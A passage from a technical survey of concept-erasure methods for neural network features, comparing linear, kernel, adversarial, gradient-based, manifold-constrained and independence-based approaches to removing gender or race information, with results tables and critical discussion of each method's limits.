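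Keeping B did not help with any of the outputs in that experiment. A profession classifier may be more accurate when it uses gender, so training may preserve or rebuild that information. Belrose and colleagues suggested scrubbing a network throughout training, but left open whether the network would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

### The case for linear erasure

The best argument for linear erasure is that networks may store and use most concepts linearly. Every layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, and interpretability researchers have found many concepts that correspond to directions in the features. If a network learned to detect gender from one direction, removing that direction may be enough to stop it from using gender. Other traces of gender may remain in the features, but the later layers won't necessarily use them, because their weights are fixed.

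Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, provide strong practical support. They asked language models to choose interview candidates, using pairs of CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. Instructions to avoid discrimination worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added details about a real company, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black candidates over White ones by 11 percentage points.

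They then edited four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. At every layer and token, they moved the features along a race direction and a gender direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. They had found the directions using names and other explicit signals in artificial examples, but the edit also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

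The edit does not even guarantee linear guardedness. The researchers divided the difference between the group means by each feature's standard deviation and projected along the result, which generally leaves the means unequal. A new probe might therefore still detect race in the edited features, although the models' decisions hardly depended on race.

The scrubbing experiment also fits the argument, since removing a few linear directions greatly changed what the models predicted. But BERT's later layers made part of speech linearly readable again without any retraining, so a concept can return even when the weights are fixed. Billa found that one linear direction can be only a small part of what distinguishes two inputs. Erasing negation from BERT's layer 11 with LEACE reduced the distance between the features of closely matched sentences by only about 10%, though some of the remaining distance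 may reflect other differences in wording.

Karvonen and Marks did not retrain their models after the edit, so their results support linear erasure for a network that stays fixed, provided its decisions are measured on realistic inputs. The results do not extend to a new classifier trained on the edited features, such as the small neural networks that recovered gender from the biographies after LEACE.

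## Erasing against kernel and neural-network probes

Researchers have extended erasure to nonlinear classifiers in two main ways. One is to map the features into a larger space, where curved boundaries become flat, and erase the concept linearly there. The other is to train a neural network to predict the concept and edit the features until that network fails.

### Linear erasure in a kernel space

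A kernel measures the similarity of two feature vectors, and it equals a dot product after some transformation Φ of both:

κ(x, y) = Φ(x)·Φ(y)

For two features, the kernel (x·y)² corresponds to the transformation

Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²)

A linear classifier on Φ(x) can use the product x₁x₂, so it solves the four-point problem that an ordinary linear probe cannot solve. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), corresponds to a transformation with infinitely many dimensions. A kernel machine scores x with a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training examples, so it never has to compute these dimensions.

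The theorem behind LEACE also holds in the kernel's space. Linear scores there do no better than a constant prediction if and only if Φ(X) has the same mean in every class. With the plain dot product, this requires only that the original features have the same mean in every class. With (x·y + 1)², their covariances must agree too. A kernel is characteristic if two different distributions never have the same mean in its space. With such a kernel, if Φ(X) has the same mean in every class, then X has the same distribution in every class, so no probe of any kind can predict the concept.

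The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and the proof uses random waves. Draw a vector of frequencies ω from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2γ in each entry. The average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over all such draws is exactly exp(−γ‖x − y‖²). Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, the squared distance between the women's mean and the men's mean in the kernel's space is

the average over ω of (C₁(ω) − C₀(ω))² + (S₁(ω) − S₀(ω))²

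where C₁(ω) and S₁(ω) are the average values of cos(ω·X) and sin(ω·X) among women, and C₀(ω) and S₀(ω) are those among men. An average of squares is zero only if the squares are zero, so equal means require the two groups to agree at every frequency. These averages together form the characteristic function, which determines a distribution completely.

In the earlier example of two normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, LEACE has nothing to remove. The average of cos(ωX) is exp(−ω²/2) in the narrow class and exp(−2ω²) in the wide one, so the Gaussian kernel detects the difference.

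### The pre-image problem

One could apply the feature map Φ of a characteristic kernel to the features and run LEACE on the result. But the edited vector is usually not Φ(x) for any feature vector x.

For example, the feature map of the kernel (x·y)² sends the two of the four points with Z = 1 to (1, √2, 1) and the two with Z = 0 to (1, −√2, 1). LEACE sets the middle entry to 0, so all four become (1, 0, 1), which reveals nothing about Z. But no feature vector maps to (1, 0, 1), because it would need x₁² = 1, x₂² = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0.

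The usual remedy is an approximate pre-image, a feature vector whose image is as close as possible to the edited one. Here the squared distance from Φ(x) to (1, 0, 1) works out to

(x₁² + x₂² − 1)² + 1

which has its minimum at every point on the circle of radius 1. Sending all four points to (1, 0) would erase Z along with everything else. Sending each point to the nearest place on the circle would only shrink the square, to (±0.71, ±0.71), and the signs would still determine Z. The erasure was perfect in the kernel's space, but after the return trip even the same kernel can recover the concept.

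A nonlinear classifier may recover the concept even from edited vectors left in the kernel's space. The guarantee does not hold there because the property of characteristic kernels concerns the means of images Φ(X), and the edited vectors are no longer images. Their class means are equal, but their distributions can differ, just as a ring and a central cluster can share a mean.

### Is the bias subspace linear?

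Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, avoided pre-images in most of their experiments. They started from the word-pair method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which is a form of principal component analysis and so has a well-known kernel version. Vargas and Cotterell found the main directions of the word-pair differences in a kernel's space and removed them from the similarity of any two words z and w:

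corrected similarity = κ(z, w) − β₁(z)β₁(w) − … − β_K(z)β_K(w)

where βₖ(w) is the component of Φ(w) along the k-th gender direction. The correction is exact, but it produces no word vectors. Only methods that work from similarities, such as kernel machines, can use it.

They tested several kernels on two sets of word embeddings, word2vec and GloVe. One test repeated Gonen and Goldberg's, in which a Gaussian kernel machine trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words classifies 4,000 others as male or female. The set was balanced, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

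| Kernel used to remove gender | word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 97.8 |
| Linear | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Gaussian | 71.6 | 75.4 |
| Sigmoid | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| Laplace | 72.0 | 91.4 |

The nonlinear kernels did no better than the linear one. Results were similar on a test of word associations and on one that counted the male words near each profession. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, though they limited the conclusion to their own kernel methods and noted that a better nonlinear method might exist.

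A classifier with 70% to 76% accuracy still finds a lot of gender information. In the experiment, these kernels removed no more of it than a linear projection did, but the remainder could still be nonlinear. The method also learns its directions only from the chosen word pairs. Each βₖ(w) is a weighted sum of the similarities between w and the words in those pairs, so a kernel that gives distant words a similarity near zero hardly corrects them. This may be why the Laplace kernel did so badly on GloVe.

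### Protection against one kernel

Two years later, both researchers helped to develop a kernel method that learns from labelled data. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) extended R-LACE, which is a game between a projection and a linear predictor, to a kernel's feature space. An exact version takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so it is impractical for more than a few hundred. They therefore used the Nyström method to approximate each image Φ(x) by a vector of 1,024 numbers, and ran ordinary R-LACE on those vectors.

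To get back to feature vectors, they trained a neural network f to minimize

‖PΦ(x) − Φ(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ(f(x))‖²

where P is the projection that removes the gender direction. The first term is small when the image of the network's output is close to the edited image. The second is small when the output's image has little left along the removed direction. Neither term has to reach zero, so the result is an approximate pre-image.

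Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe vectors of male-biased and female-biased words. Before the edit, classifiers with each kernel predicted the label with more than 99% accuracy. The table gives the percentage accuracy of new classifiers after the edit, averaged over several settings of the erasing kernel. The "Same kernel" classifier has the same kernel and settings as the erasure. The polynomial and Gaussian classifiers in the next two columns have fixed settings that differ from those used for erasure.

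| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel | Polynomial | Gaussian | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 54 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 55 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 98 | 96 | 59 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 61 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 98 | 93 | 65 | 97 |
| Equal mix of all five | 49 | 98 | 96 | 58 | 97 |

Kernel erasure gave substantial protection against classifiers using the same kernel, but almost none against other nonlinear classifiers. Changing only the settings of the polynomial kernel raised the classifier's accuracy from 59% to 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% in every row, including the one for linear erasure, so kernel erasure gave no extra protection against it.

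These results are consistent with the theorem about characteristic kernels. If the edited vectors had had equal class means in the Gaussian kernel's space, they would have been independent of gender and the neural network would have scored at chance. It scored 97%, so the means were still unequal. The method removes a single direction from an approximation of the kernel's space and then approximates the pre-image, and either step can leave a difference between the means.

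The edit did little damage, but this is less impressive because most of the concept remained. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. On BERT's features for the biographies, erasure with the Gaussian kernel lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting profession from 76.9% to 74.2%.

### Training an encoder against an adversary

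Neural networks can replace the kernel, so that nobody has to choose a transformation in advance. The oldest version changes the encoder itself. In adversarial training, an encoder feeds two classifiers. One predicts the task label, and the other, the adversary, predicts the concept. The adversary's weights change to lower its own loss, while the encoder's weights change to lower

task loss − λ · (adversary's loss)

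where λ sets how much weight the erasure gets. In practice, a gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient that comes back by −λ. One training run can then update all three parts.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether this works on about 160,000 tweets per dataset. They trained an LSTM encoder, a network that reads text one word at a time, to predict either a tweet's sentiment, as shown by its emojis, or whether it mentioned another user. The concepts were the author's race (estimated partly from dialect), gender and age. Each concept had two equally common values within each task class, so guessing would score 50%.

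The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case, which made the erasure look complete. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture and data as the adversary. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Concept | Encoder trained without adversary | Encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
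| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but little about gender or age. The attacker for race in the sentiment task scored even higher on new tweets, at 59.7%. Attackers also scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on held-out parts of the adversary's own training data, so overfitting does not explain the gap between adversary and attacker.

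The adversary and the attacker can compute the same functions, so the difference must come from how they were trained. During adversarial training, the features keep changing. Suppose the adversary predicts race from the sign of one feature. The encoder can defeat it by reversing that sign, which removes no information. By the time the adversary has adapted, the encoder may have changed again. Such an adversary scores about 50% on average, while the attacker trains on frozen features, which don't change as it learns.

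Strengthening the adversary helped only partly. Elazar and Goldberg tried up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, several values of λ, and groups of adversaries with different starting weights. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy for race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten adversaries, the encoder could no longer learn its task. No setting was best for every concept, and none removed all the information.

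### Moving features to a probe's boundary

Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) keeps the encoder frozen, so the features do not change while a probe is being trained. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) train a neural probe to convergence, edit the features so that this probe can no longer classify them, and then train a new probe on the edited features.

Let f(x) be the probe's score, positive for "woman" and negative for "man". The probe is undecided where f(x) = 0. Near x, the score is approximately linear with slope ∇f(x), the gradient, so the shortest step that should bring it to zero is

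x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

For a linear probe f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w everywhere, so the IGBP formula becomes x − w(w·x)/(w·w). This is the orthogonal projection that INLP uses, so INLP is the special case of IGBP with a linear probe.

The step is the gradient of ½f(x)², suitably scaled. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss would work less well because it contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct gender, so it nearly vanishes for the people whose gender is most obvious. The formula also needs only the probe's score, not the true label, so it can edit new biographies.

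A curved boundary allows edits that no linear projection can make. Suppose the points for women form a ring around a central cluster of points for men, and the probe's score is the distance from the centre minus a radius R. The gradient points straight outwards and has length 1, so the step moves every point to the circle of radius R. Distance from the centre then no longer separates women from men, while each point keeps its angle, which may carry other information.

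The same formula can also fail completely. In the four-point example, suppose the probe's score is x₁x₂. At (1, 1) the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the step moves the point to (0.5, 0.5). Likewise, (1, −1) moves to (0.5, −0.5). Each further step with the same kind of probe halves the features again, and after ten steps they are about a thousandth of their original size. Their signs have not changed, so Z is still fully recoverable. A probe that trains briefly from small weights may score at chance on such small values, but rescaling the inputs first would make the problem as easy as the original.

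Iskander and colleagues used probes with one hidden layer in IGBP, then tested the resulting features with different classifiers. On GloVe vectors, a Gaussian kernel machine predicted gender with 69.9% accuracy after IGBP, compared with 94.4% after INLP and 96.2% after the kernel method of Ravfogel and colleagues. On BERT's features for the biographies, the gender accuracy of a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units fell from 99.3% to 69.7% with IGBP, but only to 97.4% with the kernel method. IGBP also reduced profession accuracy from 79.9% to 78.8% and the gap in true-positive rates from 15.6 to 9.9 points.

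Some of IGBP's protection therefore carries over to other classifiers, which is an improvement over the kernel method. But chance accuracy on the biographies is about 54%, so an accuracy of 69.7% still means substantial leakage. Using wider and deeper probes inside IGBP reduced the gap in true-positive rates only slightly further. IGBP also has to store every probe it trained and run them in order on each new input.

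### MANCE

An edit that follows a probe's gradient can damage other information by moving features to values that natural text would not produce. Avitan and colleagues designed MANCE, an iterative method, to prevent this. They assume that natural features lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For sycophancy, they estimated that the manifold has 34 to 53 dimensions, while the feature spaces have hundreds or thousands. They predict that edits along this surface do less harm than equally effective edits in arbitrary directions.

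The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and CovMatch, which leave a good deal of nonlinear leakage. It then runs 60 rounds of the following steps:

1. In the first round and every eighth round after it, train a new neural probe with 512 hidden units to predict the concept from the current features.
2. For each feature vector x, find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors. Compute the main directions in which these neighbours vary. Together these directions approximate the manifold's tangent space, the flat surface that fits it best near x.
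3. Compute the gradient of the probe's score at x, scale it to length 1, and keep only the part that lies in the tangent space. Give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more, and rescale the result to a direction û of length 1.
4. Replace x with x − λ(x·û)û. Choose λ as large as possible, up to 64, without moving x further than a tenth of its average distance to its neighbours.

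Suppose x = (4, 0.2), its neighbours vary mainly along the first feature, and the tangent space contains only that direction. If the scaled gradient is (0.6, 0.8), the part in the tangent space is (0.6, 0), so û = (1, 0). If the average distance to the neighbours is 10, x may move by at most 1. The component x·û is 4, so λ is 0.25 and the new vector is (3, 0.2).

The step must be capped because the tangent space is a good approximation only near x. New probes must be trained because an edit that makes one probe fail can leave information that another can detect. The neighbours always come from the unedited features, so the estimate of the manifold does not drift as the edits accumulate.

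### Results at fixed limits on damage

Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 119 settings. Of these, 39 are the pairs of language model and concept on which they had measured leakage after LEACE and CovMatch. The other 80 use CLIP features of celebrity photographs, with each of 40 facial attributes erased in two settings. Controls are other concepts that the edit should preserve, such as profession. For each facial attribute, the controls are the five attributes most correlated with it in one setting and the five least correlated in the other.

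Stronger erasure usually reduces control accuracy more, so they compared methods with the drop in control accuracy limited to 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. For each method and setting, they took the round with the least leakage among those within the limit. A method covers a setting if at least one round stays within the limit. Average leakage includes only the covered settings, so it can be misleadingly low for a method that doesn't cover the hard ones.

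The table shows the results for text. Leakage is again measured in percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the larger class. "At chance" counts the settings where leakage is within half a point of zero. Obliviator reduces a kernel measure of the statistical dependence between the features and the concept.

| Method | Limit 1: leakage | Covered | At chance | Limit 3: leakage | Covered | At chance |
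|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGBP | 9.5 | 37 | 4 | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 13 | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE alone | 5.3 | 35 | 13 | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE after LEACE | 1.4 | 38 | 23 | 1.0 | 39 | 25 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 19 | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |
| MANCE++ without tangent space or cap | 5.7 | 20 | 7 | 9.8 | 30 | 11 |

MANCE++ reduced average leakage to zero at limits of 3, 5 and 10 points. At the strictest limit, running MANCE after LEACE without CovMatch was slightly better, because CovMatch uses up some of the permitted damage. Gender was the hardest of the three text concepts. MANCE++ reached chance on 3 of the 13 models at a limit of 1 point and on 12 at a limit of 5, while Obliviator did so on none.

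The paper is inconsistent about Obliviator's coverage on text. In the comparison above, Obliviator covers all 39 settings, but in another table it covers only 13 at the limits of 1, 3 and 5 points. The difference in coverage is clearer for photographs. With the least correlated controls, MANCE++ covered 39 of the 40 attributes at a limit of 1 point and all 40 at a limit of 3, while Obliviator covered 15 and 29. With the most correlated controls, MANCE++ covered 19 and 34 at the same limits, while Obliviator covered 2 and 15. Obliviator left no leakage on the attributes it covered.

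Averages also hide the worst cases for MANCE++. When the controls were the attributes most correlated with being male, such as lipstick and heavy makeup, a probe still predicted "male" 37.3 points better than chance at limits of 3 and 5 points, no improvement on LEACE alone. With the least correlated controls, leakage for "male" was zero. Gender and lipstick have a correlation of about 0.8 in these photographs, so an edit that keeps lipstick predictable also keeps gender predictable, whatever steps it takes.

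MANCE is slow. On one Nvidia B200 graphics processor, MANCE++ took 475 seconds to remove gender from the features of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 24 seconds for Obliviator, 20 for IGBP and 4 for LEACE. Avitan and colleagues expect a better implementation to be several times faster. For each new input, the method would still have to search for its neighbours in every round.

### Does the tangent space explain the results?

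Avitan and colleagues tested their hypothesis about manifolds with an ablation, a version of the method with one part missing, shown in the last row of the table. It follows the full gradient and uses λ = 29.31, the average value MANCE++ chose. Average leakage ranged from 5.7 to 10 points across the four limits, and many settings had no round within the limit. They attribute the difference to the manifold constraint.

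The ablation also drops the cap on each step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of following the manifold. λ multiplies a point's component along the gradient. In the example above, x = (4, 0.2) has a component of 2.56 along the full gradient, so a multiplier of 29.31 would move it by 75, while MANCE would move it by 1. Steps that large could damage the features even if they followed the manifold. An ablation with full gradients and the same cap would separate the effect of the step's direction from that of its size.

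The test of leakage was also fairly mild. The new probe had 128 hidden units and trained for 200 steps, while the probes that had already failed against MANCE had 512 units and trained for 800. Avitan and colleagues also appear to have selected the reported rounds by their scores on the test examples, which makes leakage look lower than it would on fresh data. They state that their scores come from one kind of probe and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. A larger network, a kernel machine or boosted trees might find more leakage.

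### Why defeating one probe does not guarantee protection against another

Given enough data, training a linear probe is a conclusive test because it cannot get stuck in a false minimum, but training a neural network can get stuck. If all the weights in a ReLU network are zero, its hidden and output weights receive zero gradient, so training never changes them, even on unedited features that reveal gender perfectly. When a neural-network probe fails to find gender, another starting point, a longer run or a different scale may therefore still succeed.

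The edits also remove less information than a probe's failure suggests. Setting a probe's score to zero imposes one equation on a feature vector. With 768 features, the points that satisfy it form a surface of 767 dimensions, and women and men can occupy different parts of that surface, where a second probe can separate them. Sixty rounds with eight probes remove more, but they still target eight particular functions, and each edit creates a new distribution that none of the earlier probes was trained on.

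Kernel erasure has a similar weakness. It equalizes the averages of functions that one kernel can express, but a different kernel, or the same kernel with other settings, expresses different functions. A characteristic kernel would protect against these too, but only if the edited feature vectors themselves had equal means for women and men in its space, and projection followed by an approximate pre-image does not ensure that. Protection against every probe requires the edited features to have the same distribution for both groups, so a method aiming for it has to measure and reduce the difference between the distributions directly.

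## Making features statistically independent of the concept

No probe can predict gender from edited features r(X) if the features have the same distribution among women as among men:

P(r(X) is in A | Z = 1) = P(r(X) is in A | Z = 0) for every region A of the feature space

For a concept with more than two classes, the features must have the same distribution in every class. This condition is statistical independence. LEACE makes the class means equal, which is only one consequence of independence.

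An edit can mix the two groups thoroughly without making the features independent of gender. Suppose it turns each biography into a single number, with women spread evenly over the odd numbers from 1 to 99 and men over the even numbers from 2 to 100. A cutoff predicts gender correctly at most 51% of the time, and a small neural network may do little better, but checking whether the number is odd reveals the person's gender. More generally, if an edit is invertible, a probe can recover x from r(x) and then predict gender as well as before, so the mutual information with gender is unchanged.

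Akbari and colleagues trained an encoder with four hidden layers to remove gender in a single step. Their neural-network probes fell to chance, but a kernel machine with a very narrow kernel still scored around 80%. When they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the kernel machine, so the gender information had been there all along and the networks had failed to learn it.

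### A kernel measure of dependence

To train an edit towards independence, researchers need a number that measures how far the features are from it. A common choice is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It uses one kernel, κ, to compare feature vectors and another, ℓ, to compare labels. For gender, ℓ can simply be 1 if two people have the same label and 0 if they do not. Draw three people at random, with features X, X′ and X″ and labels Z, Z′ and Z″. Then

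HSIC(X, Z) = E[κ(X, X′) ℓ(Z, Z′)] + E[κ(X, X′)] · E[ℓ(Z, Z′)] − 2E[κ(X, X′) ℓ(Z, Z″)]

If the features are independent of the labels, each expectation of a product equals the product of the expectations, so the three terms of HSIC cancel. If κ is the dot product, HSIC is the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix, which LEACE sets to zero. With a characteristic kernel such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only if the features and labels are fully independent.

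For a sample of n people, let K and L be the n × n matrices that hold κ and ℓ for every pair. The usual estimate is

(1/n²) · trace(KHLH), where H = I − 11ᵀ/n

Here 1 is a column of ones, so H subtracts averages, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries.

The four points (±1, ±1), with Z = 1 when the signs agree, make a small example. With the dot product as κ, the estimate is 0. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/4), each point has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.14 to the opposite corner, which has the same label, and 0.37 to each of the other two corners. The entries of HLH are ½ for pairs with the same label and −½ for the rest, so the estimate is

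(1/16) · (4 · ½ · 1 + 4 · ½ · 0.14 − 8 · ½ · 0.37) = 0.05

Dividing both features by ten lowers the estimate to about 0.00001, even though their signs still determine Z. An encoder could therefore appear to succeed just by shrinking its output. Akbari and colleagues prevent this by rescaling every vector to the same length before they compute HSIC. Even then, HSIC can be close to zero when gender is recoverable, for example if the two genders' features alternate at intervals much smaller than the kernel's width, like odd and even numbers on a fine scale.

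### Spreading out each group

An earlier line of work measured dependence through data compression. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced a method called FaRM. Let F be the matrix whose n rows are the edited vectors, each with d entries. The number of bits per vector needed to store F with an error of about ε is approximately

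rate(F) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) FFᵀ)

The rate is high when the vectors point in many directions and low when they resemble each other. FaRM trains a neural network to maximize

rate(F) + (n₁/n) · rate(F₁) + (n₀/n) · rate(F₀)

where F₁ and F₀ hold the n₁ women and the n₀ men, and every vector must have the same length. The two group terms make people of the same gender dissimilar, and the overall term is meant to preserve information.

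On BERT's features for the biographies, FaRM lowered a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.6% to 55.6%, close to chance, but accuracy at predicting profession also fell, from 80.9% to 55.8%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi suggest that the correlation between gender and profession caused this loss. The correlation can explain only part of the loss, since later methods kept far more profession information at similar gender accuracy.

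Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, point out that spreading out each group may not mix the groups. If the whole cloud of points expands, a curved boundary can still separate women from men. Making the cloud as compact as possible is no solution either. When the FaRM researchers subtracted the overall rate instead of adding it, gender accuracy on GloVe fell to 49.8%, but only 2 of the 300 dimensions survived. The 2023 method, KRaM, therefore keeps the overall rate near its original value b and maximizes

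rate(F; K) − λ|rate(F) − b|

where rate(F; K) is computed like rate(F), but with each entry of FFᵀ multiplied by the similarity of the two people's labels. Because labels can be more or less similar, KRaM also works for concepts that are not categories. In one test the concept was the share of Black residents in a set of crime records. A probe's mean squared error for this share rose from 0.030 to 0.104, compared with 0.251 for random features, so the erasure was partial. The error in predicting the crime rate rose from 0.046 to 0.069.

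KRaM reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from GloVe vectors to 52.6%, but the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements fell from 0.70 to 0.48. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues leave open how much information any method must distort to erase a concept fully.

Neither objective measures independence. For a concept like gender, both depend only on averages of products of two features, which stay the same if every man's feature vector changes sign. Suppose women and men are both split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so gender can't be predicted from the features. Moving the men to (−1, 0) and (0, −1) leaves both objectives unchanged, but a linear probe can now identify everyone's gender. A high value is therefore not evidence of erasure without a separate test.

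### Density matching with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger object that FaRM and KRaM learn invertible functions, which become nearly non-invertible only through training. Their own method, LEOPARD, uses an orthogonal projection, which discards information by construction. It writes the projection as P = BBᵀ, where B has k perpendicular columns of length 1, and looks for the B that makes the two groups' distributions as similar as possible. The measure of difference is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

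MMD² = E[κ(a, a′)] + E[κ(b, b′)] − 2E[κ(a, b)]

where a and a′ are the projected features of two random women and b and b′ those of two random men. This is the squared distance between the groups' means in the kernel's space. If p is the share of women, HSIC with the simple label kernel above equals 2p²(1 − p)² · MMD², so for gender the two measures have the same minimum.

LEOPARD minimizes MMD² plus a penalty that keeps the columns of B close to perpendicular, then replaces BBᵀ with the nearest exact projection. It did not remove strong linear signals well, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also ran a cascaded version that starts with an orthogonal form of LEACE. The table gives their results for BERT and the biographies, where guessing gender scores 53.5%. Code length, the measure of a probe's effort described earlier, is in kilobits, and higher values mean better erasure.

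| Method | Gender accuracy | Code length | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4% | 2.7 | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions kept | 58.8% | 193.4 | 53.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 193.5 | 54.1% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 192.2 | 65.5% |

With 150 dimensions, the cascaded version kept about ten points more profession accuracy than FaRM and had lower gender accuracy. But FaRM hid gender better when measured by code length, so which method is best depends on how leakage is measured.

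The choice of k lets a user trade erasure against utility, but a linear edit may have to discard many dimensions. As we saw with quadratic probes, just equalising two covariance matrices can require discarding at least half the dimensions. On a set of tweets where the concept was the author's race, LEOPARD kept only 15 of 300 dimensions and still did worse than FaRM at both removing race and preserving sentiment. Race could be predicted with 57.2% accuracy after LEOPARD and 53.7% after FaRM, while accuracy for sentiment was 70.2% after LEOPARD and 73.9% after FaRM. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge this limitation and plan to combine density matching with nonlinear edits.

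### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues use a nonlinear encoder and minimize HSIC directly. Their method, Obliviator, works in rounds. In each round, a small neural network turns the current features Xᵢ into a code T. Training minimizes

HSIC(T, Z) − α · HSIC(T, X) − β · HSIC(T, Xᵢ)

where X is the original feature vector and α and β are weights. The last two terms keep the code dependent on the original and current features, so that it does not become constant. The supervised version adds a similar term for the task label Y.

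A kernel step then searches for functions of T that have zero covariance with the concept but covary as strongly as possible with X, Xᵢ and, in the supervised version, Y. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, and the values of the best functions become the features for the next round. These functions can still depend on gender despite having zero covariance with it, so the next encoder has to reduce the dependence further. When the researchers trained one encoder without these rounds, gender accuracy fell at first, then levelled off above chance.

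After each round, Akbari and colleagues train new probes and plot profession accuracy against gender accuracy to show how much profession accuracy falls with each further reduction in leakage. Accuracy at predicting the unwanted concept approached chance on all three of their datasets. On frozen BERT features for the biographies, the best earlier method they tested left gender accuracy about 8 points above chance. Without profession labels, Obliviator needed 22 seconds to bring gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to bring it from 60% to chance.

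How much profession accuracy remains after erasure depends on the encoder and on the labels available. With DeepSeek features and profession labels, full erasure reduced accuracy only slightly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends on how a model represents the two attributes and does not necessarily result from their real-world association. The comparison between encoders supports the claim that representation matters, but part of the loss comes from the association and would remain with any encoder.

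Suppose half the people are women, and 10% of women and 30% of men are surgeons. A classifier that uses features independent of gender must label the same share q of women and men as surgeons. It therefore misclassifies at least |q − 0.1| of the women and |q − 0.3| of the men. The average of these is at least 10% for every q, so the classifier's accuracy cannot exceed 90%, however good the encoder is.

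### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues kept the HSIC penalty for erasure but changed how the method preserves other information. They argue that HSIC is a poor measure of preservation because rescaling a code changes its HSIC with X but doesn't add or remove information. Obliviator's normalisation handles simple rescaling, but the measure still depends on the kernel.

They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress an input and then reconstruct it. The encoder turns x into a code r(x) of 512 numbers. The decoder g receives this code together with the person's gender z, and tries to reproduce x. Training minimizes

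average ‖x − g(r(x), z)‖² + λ · HSIC(r(X), Z)

The decoder receives gender separately from the code, so removing gender from the code need not harm the reconstruction, while removing any other information does. Downstream models receive only the code, and training requires no profession labels.

The table compares profession accuracy at similar levels of gender accuracy. Guessing gender gives 53.7% accuracy. All figures are approximate, read from the methods' trade-off curves.

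| Encoder | Gender accuracy | Autoencoder | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% without profession labels, 61% with them |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

On BERT the autoencoder kept 18 points more profession accuracy than the version of Obliviator that also works without profession labels. The LLaMA comparison is less informative about full erasure because gender accuracy there was still about nine points above chance. For each method, Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs, so all the curves look somewhat better than those from a typical run.

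Other probes recovered little more gender information from the BERT codes. A kernel machine predicted gender with 54.3% accuracy, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples, with 56.8%. On one of the tweet datasets, however, the nearest-neighbour classifier predicted race with 57.3% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for guessing.

### Why reconstruction and independence are enough

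Simai and colleagues support the design with a theorem. In it, a person's features are X = f(U, Z), where Z is the concept and U is everything else in the features, and the code is T = r(X). The theorem assumes that U is independent of Z and that different pairs (U, Z) always give different features. It also treats all the variables as discrete, so that entropy H measures uncertainty in the ordinary way.

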